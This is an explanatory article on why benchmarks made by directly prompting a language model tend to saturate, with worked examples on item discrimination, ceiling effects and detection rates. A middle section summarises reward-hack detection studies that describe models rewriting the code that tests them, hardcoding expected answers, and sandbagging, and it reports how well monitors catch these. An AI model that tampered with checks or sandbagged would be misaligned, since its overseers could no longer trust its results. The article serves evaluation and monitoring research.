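# Why benchmarks built by directly prompting a language model can fail to separate models, and how to measure discriminative power

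## What does it mean for a benchmark to separate models?

A benchmark for language models is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Both uses depend on comparing models. If a good model scores 71% and a mediocre one scores 48%, the benchmark has separated them. If both score 98%, it hasn't, and the scores alone don't show whether the models are equally able or the questions were too easy to reveal a difference.

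Many test sets now consist of questions that a language model wrote. These sets take little work to make, but the models being tested sometimes answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores cluster just below 100%.

### An example: finding the flaw in an experiment

Suppose a benchmark asks models to read short plans for experiments and say whether each plan contains a flaw. One of the plans goes like this:

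A grower wants to know whether a new fertiliser raises tomato yields. The grower gives it to the 20 plants along the south wall of a greenhouse and none to the 20 along the north wall, then compares the weight of the fruit after ten weeks.

The plan is flawed because the south side gets more sun in the northern hemisphere, so a heavier crop there could come from the light rather than the fertiliser. Drawing lots to decide which plants got the fertiliser would have avoided this problem.

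The plan and its label, the answer that counts as correct, together make up an *item*. The uneven light is a *planted fault*. Whoever made the item put it there on purpose, and so should know the right answer from the start. Other benchmarks plant factual errors in a summary, or a reward hack, which is a way for a program to get a high score without doing the task. A *generator* is a language model that writes items. A benchmark's *panel* is the set of models whose scores people use to judge or build it.

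Suppose there are 100 plans, 50 faulty and 50 sound, and a model flags 47 of the faulty ones. Its *detection rate* is 47/50, or 94%. It also flags 10 of the sound plans, so its *false-positive rate* is 10/50, or 20%. Readers need both numbers because a model that always answers "flawed" would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%. The overall score often combines the two as accuracy. Here the first model judged 47 + 40 = 87 plans correctly, for an accuracy of 87%. The model that always answers "flawed" would score 50% on these plans, but 100% on a benchmark with only faulty plans.

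Even this scoring is lenient, because a model can flag the greenhouse plan for an irrelevant reason, such as ten weeks being an unusual length of time, and still get the point. A stricter rule would require the model to name the flaw.

### Direct prompting

The simplest way to get 100 such plans is to ask a generator for them:

> Write 100 short experiment plans from different sciences. Put a serious methodological flaw in half of them and leave the other half sound. After each plan, say whether it is flawed and, if so, describe the flaw.

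This is *direct prompting*, which uses a single instruction. It skips staged construction (writing a sound plan, then adding a fault, then checking that the fault is hard to see) and uses no feedback from the models that will later take the test.

A language model can produce in minutes what would take a specialist days, using only some computing time, and it supplies the labels as well. The benchmark's owner can also replace the questions at any time. This is useful because questions published on the web can end up in the training data of later models, which may then remember the answers. But new questions may help less than people hope. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks with public test data and 4 with private data, and found no meaningful difference in how tightly the top models' scores bunched, though four private benchmarks are too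 few for a firm conclusion.

People tried to generate test questions mechanically before language models existed. *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (Linn, 1980) discusses rules that John Bormuth had proposed ten years earlier for turning the sentences of a text into questions. Some of the resulting questions made little sense, and those that did often looked trivial next to questions by experienced item writers. A modern generator produces far better prose than those rules did, but the instruction above doesn't specify how hard a flaw should be to spot or which models the benchmark should separate.

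### Four plans and four models

How much an item helps separate models depends on which models pass it. Suppose a long earlier test has established that models A and B are strong and models C and D are weak, and all four now judge four plans. The last column of the table gives a simple measure of *item discrimination*, which is how strongly success on one item is associated with ability on the whole test. The measure is the number of passes in the strong group minus the number in the weak group, divided by the number of models in each group.

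| Plan | A (strong) | B (strong) | C (weak) | D (weak) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No untreated plants at all | pass | pass | pass | pass | (2 − 2)/2 = 0 |
| Flaw turns on an obscure chemical reaction | fail | fail | fail | fail | (0 − 0)/2 = 0 |
| Treated plants get more sun | pass | pass | fail | fail | (2 − 0)/2 = +1 |
| Real flaw, but the label says "sound" | fail | fail | pass | pass | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 |
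| **Total** | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

Every model scores 50%. The plan about sunlight separates strong models from weak ones, but the mislabeled plan cancels that difference because the strong models, A and B, lose a point for noticing a flaw that the generator missed when it wrote the label. Without the mislabeled plan, the strong models score two out of three and the weak ones score one out of three. Removing the plan with the missing control group or the one with the obscure chemistry instead would change every model's percentage but leave them all tied.

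Real benchmarks do contain items that only weak models pass. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang et al., 2026) examined 15 widely used benchmarks and found questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model of the same family got wrong. The proportion of such questions varied widely between benchmarks. They may result from wrong labels or from lucky guesses, which are more likely on yes-or-no questions.

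### Where the idea of item discrimination comes from

The measure in the table comes from classical test theory, the statistics that psychologists developed over the first half of the twentieth century to judge exams and intelligence tests. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace its foundations to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who was publishing on the subject by 1904. The basic model, as Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, set it out, is a single equation:

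X = T + E

X is the score someone gets, T is the "true score" they would average over many equivalent versions of the test, and E is error. In 1924 the statistician Truman Kelley showed that the reliability of a test, which is the correlation between two equivalent versions of it, equals the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores.

Test builders care about spread because reliability falls when true scores are closer together, even if the error stays the same. If the true scores in a group typically lie 10 points from the average and error typically adds or subtracts 3, reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92. If the true scores typically lie only 1 point from the average and the error is unchanged, reliability drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, which means that nine tenths of the variance in the results is due to chance.

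For single items, testers settled on the subtraction used in the table. *Item Discrimination Indices* (Linacre, 2002) describes the usual method, which compares the top and bottom 27% of test-takers, a cut that goes back to Kelley. By Robert Ebel's 1954 rule of thumb, a value of 0.4 or more is high and anything under 0.2 is low. *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics* (Findley, 1954) gives a mathematical justification for using such a crude difference.

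Hambleton and Jones stress that these item statistics depend on who took the test, a well-known weakness that matters a good deal for language models. If we give the sunlight plan to four strong models, all of them pass, and its discrimination falls from +1 to 0 even though the item is unchanged. Researchers later developed item response theory, which describes each item by a curve of success against ability, partly to avoid this dependence.

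### Difficulty, saturation, discriminative power and validity

People often use these four words almost interchangeably, so they assume a "hard" benchmark is a good one.

*Difficulty* is how often test-takers fail. (Classical test theory instead records the share who pass, so an item with a high "difficulty" is easy.) A difficult benchmark does not necessarily separate models. Qian and colleagues ran 11 open models, most of them small and all now old, on their 15 benchmarks. Scores ranged from 24% to 53% on SIQA, a test of social common sense, and from 30% to 89% on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. SIQA was harder for these models, but its range of scores was only half as wide. It also had the worst record of the 15 benchmarks for questions that smaller models passed and larger ones failed, so part of its difficulty may come from bad questions.

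A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer reliably separates the strongest models. Akhtar and colleagues also require those models' scores to be close to the ceiling, the highest score the test allows in practice. When the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling, such as around 30%, they call it stagnation, because the same questions may still separate better models later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, notes that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. It will catch a very weak model but can't reliably rank the best ones.

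*Discriminative power* is how well a benchmark's scores distinguish models of different ability, beyond what chance would produce. Like the item statistics, it depends on both the benchmark and the panel of models tested. Scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 49% to 87% across Qian and colleagues' panel, but the benchmark no longer separates the strongest current models much. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that developers published no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which several leading models had passed 90%. The same study points out that companies can have other reasons to leave a score out, so a missing score does not by itself prove that a benchmark has stopped separating models.

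*Validity* concerns what someone can properly conclude from a score. Suppose the generator writes a slightly longer plan whenever it hides a flaw. Models that pick up on length would do well and the others badly. However widely the scores spread, they would not measure how well the models judge experiments. A trace like this, which reveals an item's label to a model that isn't using the ability under test, is an *artefact*.

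### Ranking models and checking a level

Whether bunched scores are a problem depends on what the test is for. A laboratory that wants the best available flaw-finder needs a ranking. Another laboratory may already have a model and only need to know whether it catches at least 95% of flaws while raising a false alarm on no more than 5% of sound plans. If every model in the panel meets both thresholds, the benchmark has failed to rank them, but it still gives the second laboratory the information it needs.

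Educational testers call a ranking norm-referenced and a level check criterion-referenced. Popham, in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, argues that these terms describe how someone interprets a score rather than the test itself. The purpose of a test still affects which questions its builders choose. Builders of ranking tests favour items that about half of the test-takers get right, while builders of level checks need items that represent the work being tested, however many people pass them.

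The usual view is that scores need to spread out only when a benchmark ranks models, not when it checks whether a model reaches a required level. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this view an error because it judges items by the statistics of whichever sample took them. His objection has merit, since a flaw-finding test that even a guessing model would pass doesn't show that a model has reached the required level. A level check therefore needs items that a model below that level would fail, even if none of the models currently being tested is below it.

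Easy items can spoil a level check in another way. Linn observed that going from "75% of the answers were right" to "can answer 75% of questions of this kind" is already an inference and needs evidence. If the 50 faulty plans contain only blatant flaws, a detection rate of 98% shows that a model finds blatant flaws, but doesn't justify using it to screen real plans. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar distinction. When top models all score near the maximum on a valid, well-designed benchmark, they may have mastered the task, but when the benchmark lacks depth, the same scores can hide differences that matter.

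### How fast benchmarks fill up

Many benchmarks now saturate within two years of release. For each of 60 text benchmarks in current use, Akhtar and colleagues computed an index of how small the gaps between the top five models' scores were relative to statistical uncertainty. By that index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample showed little saturation, but this may be because they were recent rather than because their items were synthetic.

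Expensive, carefully built tests can also fail to separate models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the task suite, and too few long tasks remained to estimate its time horizon precisely. The estimate for its predecessor, two and a half months older, was about five hours. By November, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

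## Why do near-ceiling detection rates hide differences between models?

On a 100-item test, a model that scores 99% has failed one item and a model that scores 98% has failed two. One lucky guess could close that gap. But if the gap is real, it matters, because the second model makes twice as many mistakes. Given 10,000 faulty experiment plans, it would miss about 200 flaws and the first model about 100.

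### What one point is worth near the top

How much ability a one-point gap represents depends on how scores rise with ability. The usual assumption is a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flattens toward 0% and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

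C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α set to 1, we can turn the formula around and read ability off the score:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

The fraction in brackets is the odds of a pass. At 98% the odds are 49 to 1, and ln 49 is 3.89. At 99% they are 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.60. The difference in ability is therefore about 0.70. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and ln 1 is 0. The same increase in ability would raise its odds to about 2 to 1 and its score to 67%, a gain of 17 points instead of one.

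Estimates for real models show the same effect. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The scale assigns WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on it and GPT-5 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models' abilities, it would predict 37% and 63%.

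Any S-shaped curve compresses differences near the top, but the amount depends on the curve's shape. If we use a curve based on the normal distribution instead, going from 98% to 99% takes the same increase in ability as going from 50% to only 61%. Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't fully capture a model's ability. Claude models, for example, did better than their formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

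### How many items it takes

A small gap would be no problem if chance variation shrank just as fast. It does shrink near the ceiling, but more slowly. The standard formula for the number of items each model must answer is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true pass rates. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so two equally good models would appear different 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, so the test would detect the difference between p₁ and p₂ 80% of the time. For 98% against 99%, n is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

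Every row of this table has the same difference in ability on the logistic scale:

| True pass rates | Gap in points | Items per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 67% | 17 | about 130 |
| 90% and 94.8% | 4.8 | about 480 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | about 2,300 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 | about 4,700 |

Between the first row and the third, the gap becomes 17 times smaller, while the chance variation per item becomes only 4 times smaller. The number of items needed grows with the square of the ratio of variation to gap, so the third row needs about (17/4)² ≈ 18 times as many items as the first. If the score is a detection rate, only the faulty cases count as items, so the imaginary benchmark with 50 faulty plans is too small even for the first row.

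The formula assumes that each model answers a separate random sample of unrelated items, once each. Variations on one template provide less information than the same number of unrelated items, so a test made of them has to be longer. In practice, both models usually answer the same items, and comparing their results item by item can reduce the number of items needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a fuller version of the formula that also accounts for variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question more than once.

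Wrong labels make models even harder to tell apart. Suppose 2% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong. A model that judges 99% of cases correctly then scores about 97.0%, and one that judges 98% correctly scores about 96.1%. The gap is slightly smaller and the chance variation is larger, so telling the two models apart takes about 5,700 items instead of about 2,300. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks for this reason and found that wrong labels had been hiding real failures, some on elementary-school word problems.

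Even a perfect score can be very weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts on which a model produces no harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and that test size and age predicted saturation most consistently among the properties they examined. This fits the calculation, but it is weaker support than it appears because they compute the uncertainty in their saturation index from the number of items, so some of the association between size and saturation follows from the definition.

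Testers can also require more correct answers for each point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. On single tries, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the scores were 92.4% and 63.0%. Some of this widening is automatic, since one wrong answer in sixteen now fails the whole group, and the margins of error grew too. Even so, the gap went from about 2.2 times the combined margin of error to about 3.4 times. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol also grew, from 0.5 points to 5.5, but stayed within the margin of error.

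### One weak model can hide saturation

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward-hack detectors, shows the ceiling effect in real data. It merges parts of eleven public datasets in which a detector reads a record of an AI model's work and judges whether the model cheated. The main experiment used 5,021 cases from six of the datasets, about half of them hacks and half honest work. The detectors were six inexpensive language models with no extra training for the task. Each estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a case showed reward hacking, and 50 or more counted as a flag.

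The next table gives accuracy for two of the categories, counting honest cases as well as hacks. In *reward tampering*, a model rewrites the code that checks its work. In *evaluation gaming*, it passes an automatic check without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. Grok 4.1 Fast, the sixth detector, is missing because its provider withdrew it before the tests were complete.

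| Detector | Reward tampering (334 cases) | Evaluation gaming (up to 1,976 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 78.8% |
| *Range of these four* | *1.5 points* | *12.9 points* |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 85.6% |
| *Range of all five* | *41.9 points* | *12.9 points* |

On tampering, the best of the first four detectors made one error and the worst made six. If two equally good detectors made seven errors between them on different cases, the errors would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

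On the logistic scale, Gemini leads Scout on tampering by 1.8 units of ability, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 units either way. On evaluation gaming, it leads by 1.1 units, with a margin of about 0.2. The difference in ability on tampering could be larger than the one on evaluation gaming, or it could be zero, because the models made too few errors on the tampering cases to estimate it precisely.

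Adding GPT-5 Nano to the other four detectors widens the range on tampering from 1.5 points to 42 but leaves the range on evaluation gaming unchanged. Tampering still barely separates the top four, but its range across all five detectors would make it look like the better test. A benchmark can have a large range even when it is saturated at the top, so a measure of spread has to account for which detectors the gaps separate.

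### Where the easy and hard cases came from

All 334 tampering cases come from *Countdown-Code* (2026), an environment built around an arithmetic game. A model must write an expression that uses each of the given numbers once and equals a target, and it can also edit the file that tests its answer. Nobody told the model to cheat in these cases, so the results aren't evidence about direct prompting. Quan and colleagues labeled a case as a hack exactly when the rewritten test file no longer checked which numbers the expression used. Every hack therefore has the same visible sign, which is probably one reason the detectors found them so easily.

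One of the harder sources, however, consists of cases that a language model wrote on request. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used Claude agents to write TRACE, a set of 517 long coding sessions with and without hacks, and had software engineers check them. The process had several stages, so it wasn't direct prompting. The best model they tested scored 63%. They call this a detection rate, but it is an F1 score averaged over hacked and honest cases, which also penalizes false alarms, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary detection rate.

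TRACE and MALT, a dataset from METR, contain long sessions in which a model uses tools over many turns. The four stronger detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these two sources than on the other four, mostly because their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution against attributing the drop to tool use itself. The two groups of sources also differ in task, length, mix of hacks, and how people obtained and checked the cases, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

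Harder cases also didn't spread the detectors much further apart. The four stronger detectors had accuracies of 88% to 96% on the easier sources and 76% to 83% on the harder ones, a slightly narrower range. GPT-5 Nano, which was last by a wide margin on the easier sources, had the highest accuracy of the five on the harder ones, at 83.0% compared with Gemini's 82.5%.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-positive rate

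GPT-5 Nano's main weakness was false alarms. It flagged 35.3% of the honest cases across all six sources, while Gemini flagged 2.2%.

A detection rate alone would hide this. The overall results in *RH-Detect* list accuracy and false-positive rate, and we can work out the detection rate from those, because hacks make up 51.1% of the cases:

accuracy = 0.511 × detection rate + 0.489 × (1 − false-positive rate)

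For GPT-5 Nano, 0.753 = 0.511 × detection rate + 0.489 × 0.647, which gives a detection rate of about 85%. The same calculation for the other models gives the first column below. The last column, AUROC, combines both kinds of error.

| Detector | Detection rate (derived) | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 93% | 9.4% | 0.960 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 90% | 3.5% | 0.962 |
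| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89% | 2.2% | 0.960 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86% | 6.4% | 0.936 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85% | 35.3% | 0.817 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 6.2% | 0.890 |

GPT-5 Nano nearly ties with Maverick on detection rate and scores well above Scout, but it does so by flagging liberally, including more than a third of all honest work. Detection rate doesn't penalize these false positives, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

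The same thing happens outside reward hacking. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests models on spotting money laundering. Most language models found far more of the illicit transfers than a conventional classifier did, but they also flagged nearly three times as many transfers as were illicit. Even if they had caught every illicit transfer, almost two thirds of their flags would have been wrong.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 1,505 cases of misbehavior, each with a matching harmless case as a control. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms. A difference in detection rate between two models may therefore reflect only how suspicious each one is by default. The instructions can shift this too. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o wrongly rejected more correct programs as the prompts became more complex. (Readers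 who compare the figures should know that this study calls a rejected correct program a false *negative*, because it treats "correct" as the positive answer.)

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

When a detector gives a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, testers can move its threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold produces the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Two detectors are easiest to compare at the same false-positive rate.

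Suppose detectors A and B both catch 98% of faulty plans, but A flags 2% of sound plans and B flags 20%. To bring B's false-positive rate down to 2%, we have to raise its threshold for flagging a plan, which makes it miss more faulty plans. The size of the drop in detection depends on how B's scores are distributed. If the scores for faulty and sound plans follow two bell curves of equal width, B's detection rate drops to 80%, 18 points below A's.

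The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest AUROC in the table above, at 0.817.

But AUROC scores can also cluster near the maximum. In the imaginary example, A has an AUROC of 0.998 and B has 0.980. These look nearly the same because the area under the curve includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those with a false-positive rate of 60%, where both detectors catch practically everything. In *RH-Detect*, the top three detectors all score about 0.96.

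A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss bad cases. METR (2025) reported that its best monitors reached an AUROC on MALT of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one could. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors missed 10% to 20% of the bad cases. METR warned that the cases it produced by telling models to misbehave are often obvious, and that a good result on them isn't enough to show that a monitor would catch real misbehavior.

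Setting a threshold reliably at a fixed false-positive rate takes many sound cases. With 50 sound plans, a rate of 2% means one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the single sound plan that looks most suspicious. With 1,000 sound plans, it depends on 20. A model that only answers yes or no gives just one point on the curve, so a tester can only report its detection rate and false-positive rate.

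All these measures reach their ceiling once the scores for faulty and sound cases stop overlapping. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on open-ended cases like those in the test, and its AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.997. On multiple-choice items about reward hacking, the same training lowered its AUROC from 0.587 to 0.445, which is worse than guessing. At 0.997, moving the threshold or summarizing the scores differently can improve the result very little. Telling two such detectors apart takes either very many similar cases or cases that are harder to classify.

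## Why does simply asking a model for test items tend to produce easy ones?

Four explanations are plausible. A generator may keep only the problems it can solve, or it may return the most typical cases. It may also be unable to predict how hard its items are, or which of them would separate a strong model from a weak one. The evidence is uneven, both for these explanations and for the claim that generated items are easier.

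### The same two tests, written by people and by a model

The best comparison of human-written and model-written items is in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two reading tests originally written by people. DROP tests counting, arithmetic and comparison with numbers from a passage, and CondaQA tests understanding of negation. A CondaQA passage might say that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question asks whether he could use the guitar afterwards. The same question is asked about three edited versions of the passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what it covers (now the guitar burns too), and one removes it. Answering correctly for all four passages is much harder than for one.

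Simple prompts, including ones based on the original instructions for crowdworkers, produced few valid questions. The first prompts that Gill and colleagues wrote from scratch gave 6 valid questions out of 16 for CondaQA and 4 out of 16 for DROP. They then split the task into steps, generated eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate call to a model. In larger samples of the resulting questions, 73% were valid for CondaQA and 89% for DROP.

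Sixteen language-technology researchers compared the generated questions with the human-written originals. They rated the generated ones valid slightly more often (64.5% against 58.1% on CondaQA, 81.2% against 78.1% on DROP) and preferred them somewhat more often. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated questions were simpler and kept closer to the guidelines, while crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines in their own ways. So a reviewer who checks items against a specification may favor simple items that follow it closely, and these also tend to be easy.

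Five models then took both versions. Each cell of the table gives the score on the human version first, then the score on the generated version. The DROP scores measure how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Model tested | CondaQA, one passage | CondaQA, all four passages | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
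| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |
| *Range* | *11.2 → 7.8* | *14.0 → 15.9* | *23.8 → 16.3* |

The generated version was easier in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The range of scores shrank by about a third on single passages and on DROP, but not when a model had to get all four passages right.

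Most of GPT-4o's 23-point gain on the generated DROP questions seems to come from the choice of human questions for the comparison. Gill and colleagues needed questions for which people had also written edits, and this subset was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, since o3-mini scored 72.4% on both the sample and the full set of human questions.

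Gill and colleagues also conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones for ranking models, but this claim is weaker than the one about difficulty. GPT-4o went from last place to first on CondaQA, but only 59 generated questions remained for the single-passage scores, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. On DROP, all five models kept the same order.

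The prompts had several stages, so the study compared staged generation, rather than direct prompting, with crowdsourcing. Gill and colleagues wonder whether the extra structure made the questions more valid but less difficult. They also kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removed ambiguous questions and probably some hard ones.

### Keeping the problems it can solve

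A model that writes a test question usually has to supply the answer too. If the test's builder then has the model solve each question from scratch and discards the ones it gets wrong, the hard questions are the most likely to be discarded.

Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and the generator solves 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Keeping only the items it solves leaves 0.40 hard items for every 0.98 easy ones, so the share of hard items falls from 50% to 0.40/1.38, or 29%. A second model with the same success rates, but with mistakes unrelated to the generator's, would score 69% on the whole pool and 81% on the remaining items. A weaker model that solves 90% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones would go from 55% to 70%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 14 points to 11.5. Real models tend to fail on the same items, which would raise scores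 on the remaining items further.

Direct prompting, though, doesn't filter out questions that are too hard for the generator, so they stay in the test with wrong answers. Such filtering makes tests easier mainly when builders use the generator to check its own work. With a bare prompt, the generator's inability to answer hard questions leads to bad labels more than to easy items.

Some evidence suggests that a generator's ability limits how hard its items can be. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) mentions in passing that larger or more capable models wrote substantially harder problems under the same kind of prompt. The paper includes this observation to explain why its experiment used a single model both to write and to solve the problems.

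The CondaQA results fit less well. People supplied the answers there, so the generator did not need to be able to solve its own questions, yet they were still easier. GPT-4 Turbo also got a fifth of its own single-passage questions wrong. Its score rose by only 3 points on the questions it had written, while GPT-4o gained 14 and o3-mini 11. If the questions were easy because they suited the generator's own abilities, GPT-4 Turbo should have been among the models that gained most.

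*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) provides a counterexample from competitive programming. In its system, a language model starts from an existing contest problem and writes a new one, along with two solutions. One solution is meant to be fast. The other uses brute force, trying every possibility, which is hard to get wrong but too slow for large inputs. For example, to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a target, brute force checks every pair. That works for 50 numbers, but a list of a million has about 500 billion pairs, so a contestant has to find a faster method. The system accepts a new problem only if both solutions give the same output on every test case.

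Of the problems that passed this check, 94% were correct, and competitive programmers in the top 0.3% judged some of them good enough for real contests. Zhou and colleagues found that models could write valid problems of this kind and then fail to solve them. This can happen because someone who builds a problem around a trick already knows the trick, while a solver has to find it.

Planted flaws have the same asymmetry. A generator writing the greenhouse plan can start with uneven light and build the experiment around it, without having to detect uneven light in someone else's plan. Its ability to detect a flaw therefore doesn't strictly limit the flaws it can plant, but it still has to come up with them.

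### Returning the typical case

A language model tends to produce text that is likely given its training data. If it is asked for an experiment with a serious flaw, it is likely to give a textbook example, such as a missing control group, a tiny sample, or volunteers who chose their own treatment. In a set of 50 such experiments, many will repeat the same flaw with different surface details. The models being tested were trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to recognise these flaws.

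This also makes a test smaller than it looks. If n items fall into groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items of the same group, the test carries about as much information as this many unrelated items:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 50 faulty plans use five flaws ten times each, and results on plans with the same flaw have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 plans provide about as much information as 50/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 9, independent plans. A model tends to catch either all ten sunlight problems or none of them, so it can gain ten points from a single insight.

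The evidence for this mechanism is mostly anecdotal. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025) reports that a collection of AI-generated physics exercises contained a disproportionate number of "run-of-the-mill standard problems" that took one or two steps, with repetitive scenarios that differed only slightly. This was the researchers' subjective observation after reading and solving every problem, and they had no matched set of human problems to compare with. The exercises were also meant as practice for students, for whom standard problems are often appropriate.

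Gill and colleagues' measurements of question length support this. Generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and human ones 27, and about two thirds of the human questions were longer than 20 words, compared with a quarter of the generated ones. Length is a crude proxy for difficulty, since a short question can be very hard. Still, the crowdworkers were evidently doing something the generator wasn't, and Gill and colleagues suspect it was the variety and occasional invention that people add when they interpret instructions loosely.

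A typical item isn't always easy. A typical problem from the last round of a mathematics olympiad is very hard, and a prompt that asks for one will shift the generator's output toward that kind of text. The mechanism predicts easy items when the request is generic, as in "write 100 experiment plans with flaws", but it predicts items that resemble one another for both kinds of request.

### Misjudging how hard an item is

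A model can only aim for a level of difficulty if it has some idea how hard its items are. Several studies have tested whether models can judge difficulty by asking them how hard existing exam questions are and comparing their answers with how hard the questions were for human students.

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used 1,443 multiple-choice items from a college admission test of reading and writing, each labelled easy, medium or hard in the test's metadata. They scored the models on 217 held-out items. The next table shows how four models labelled the 65 hard items in that set when given no examples.

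| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

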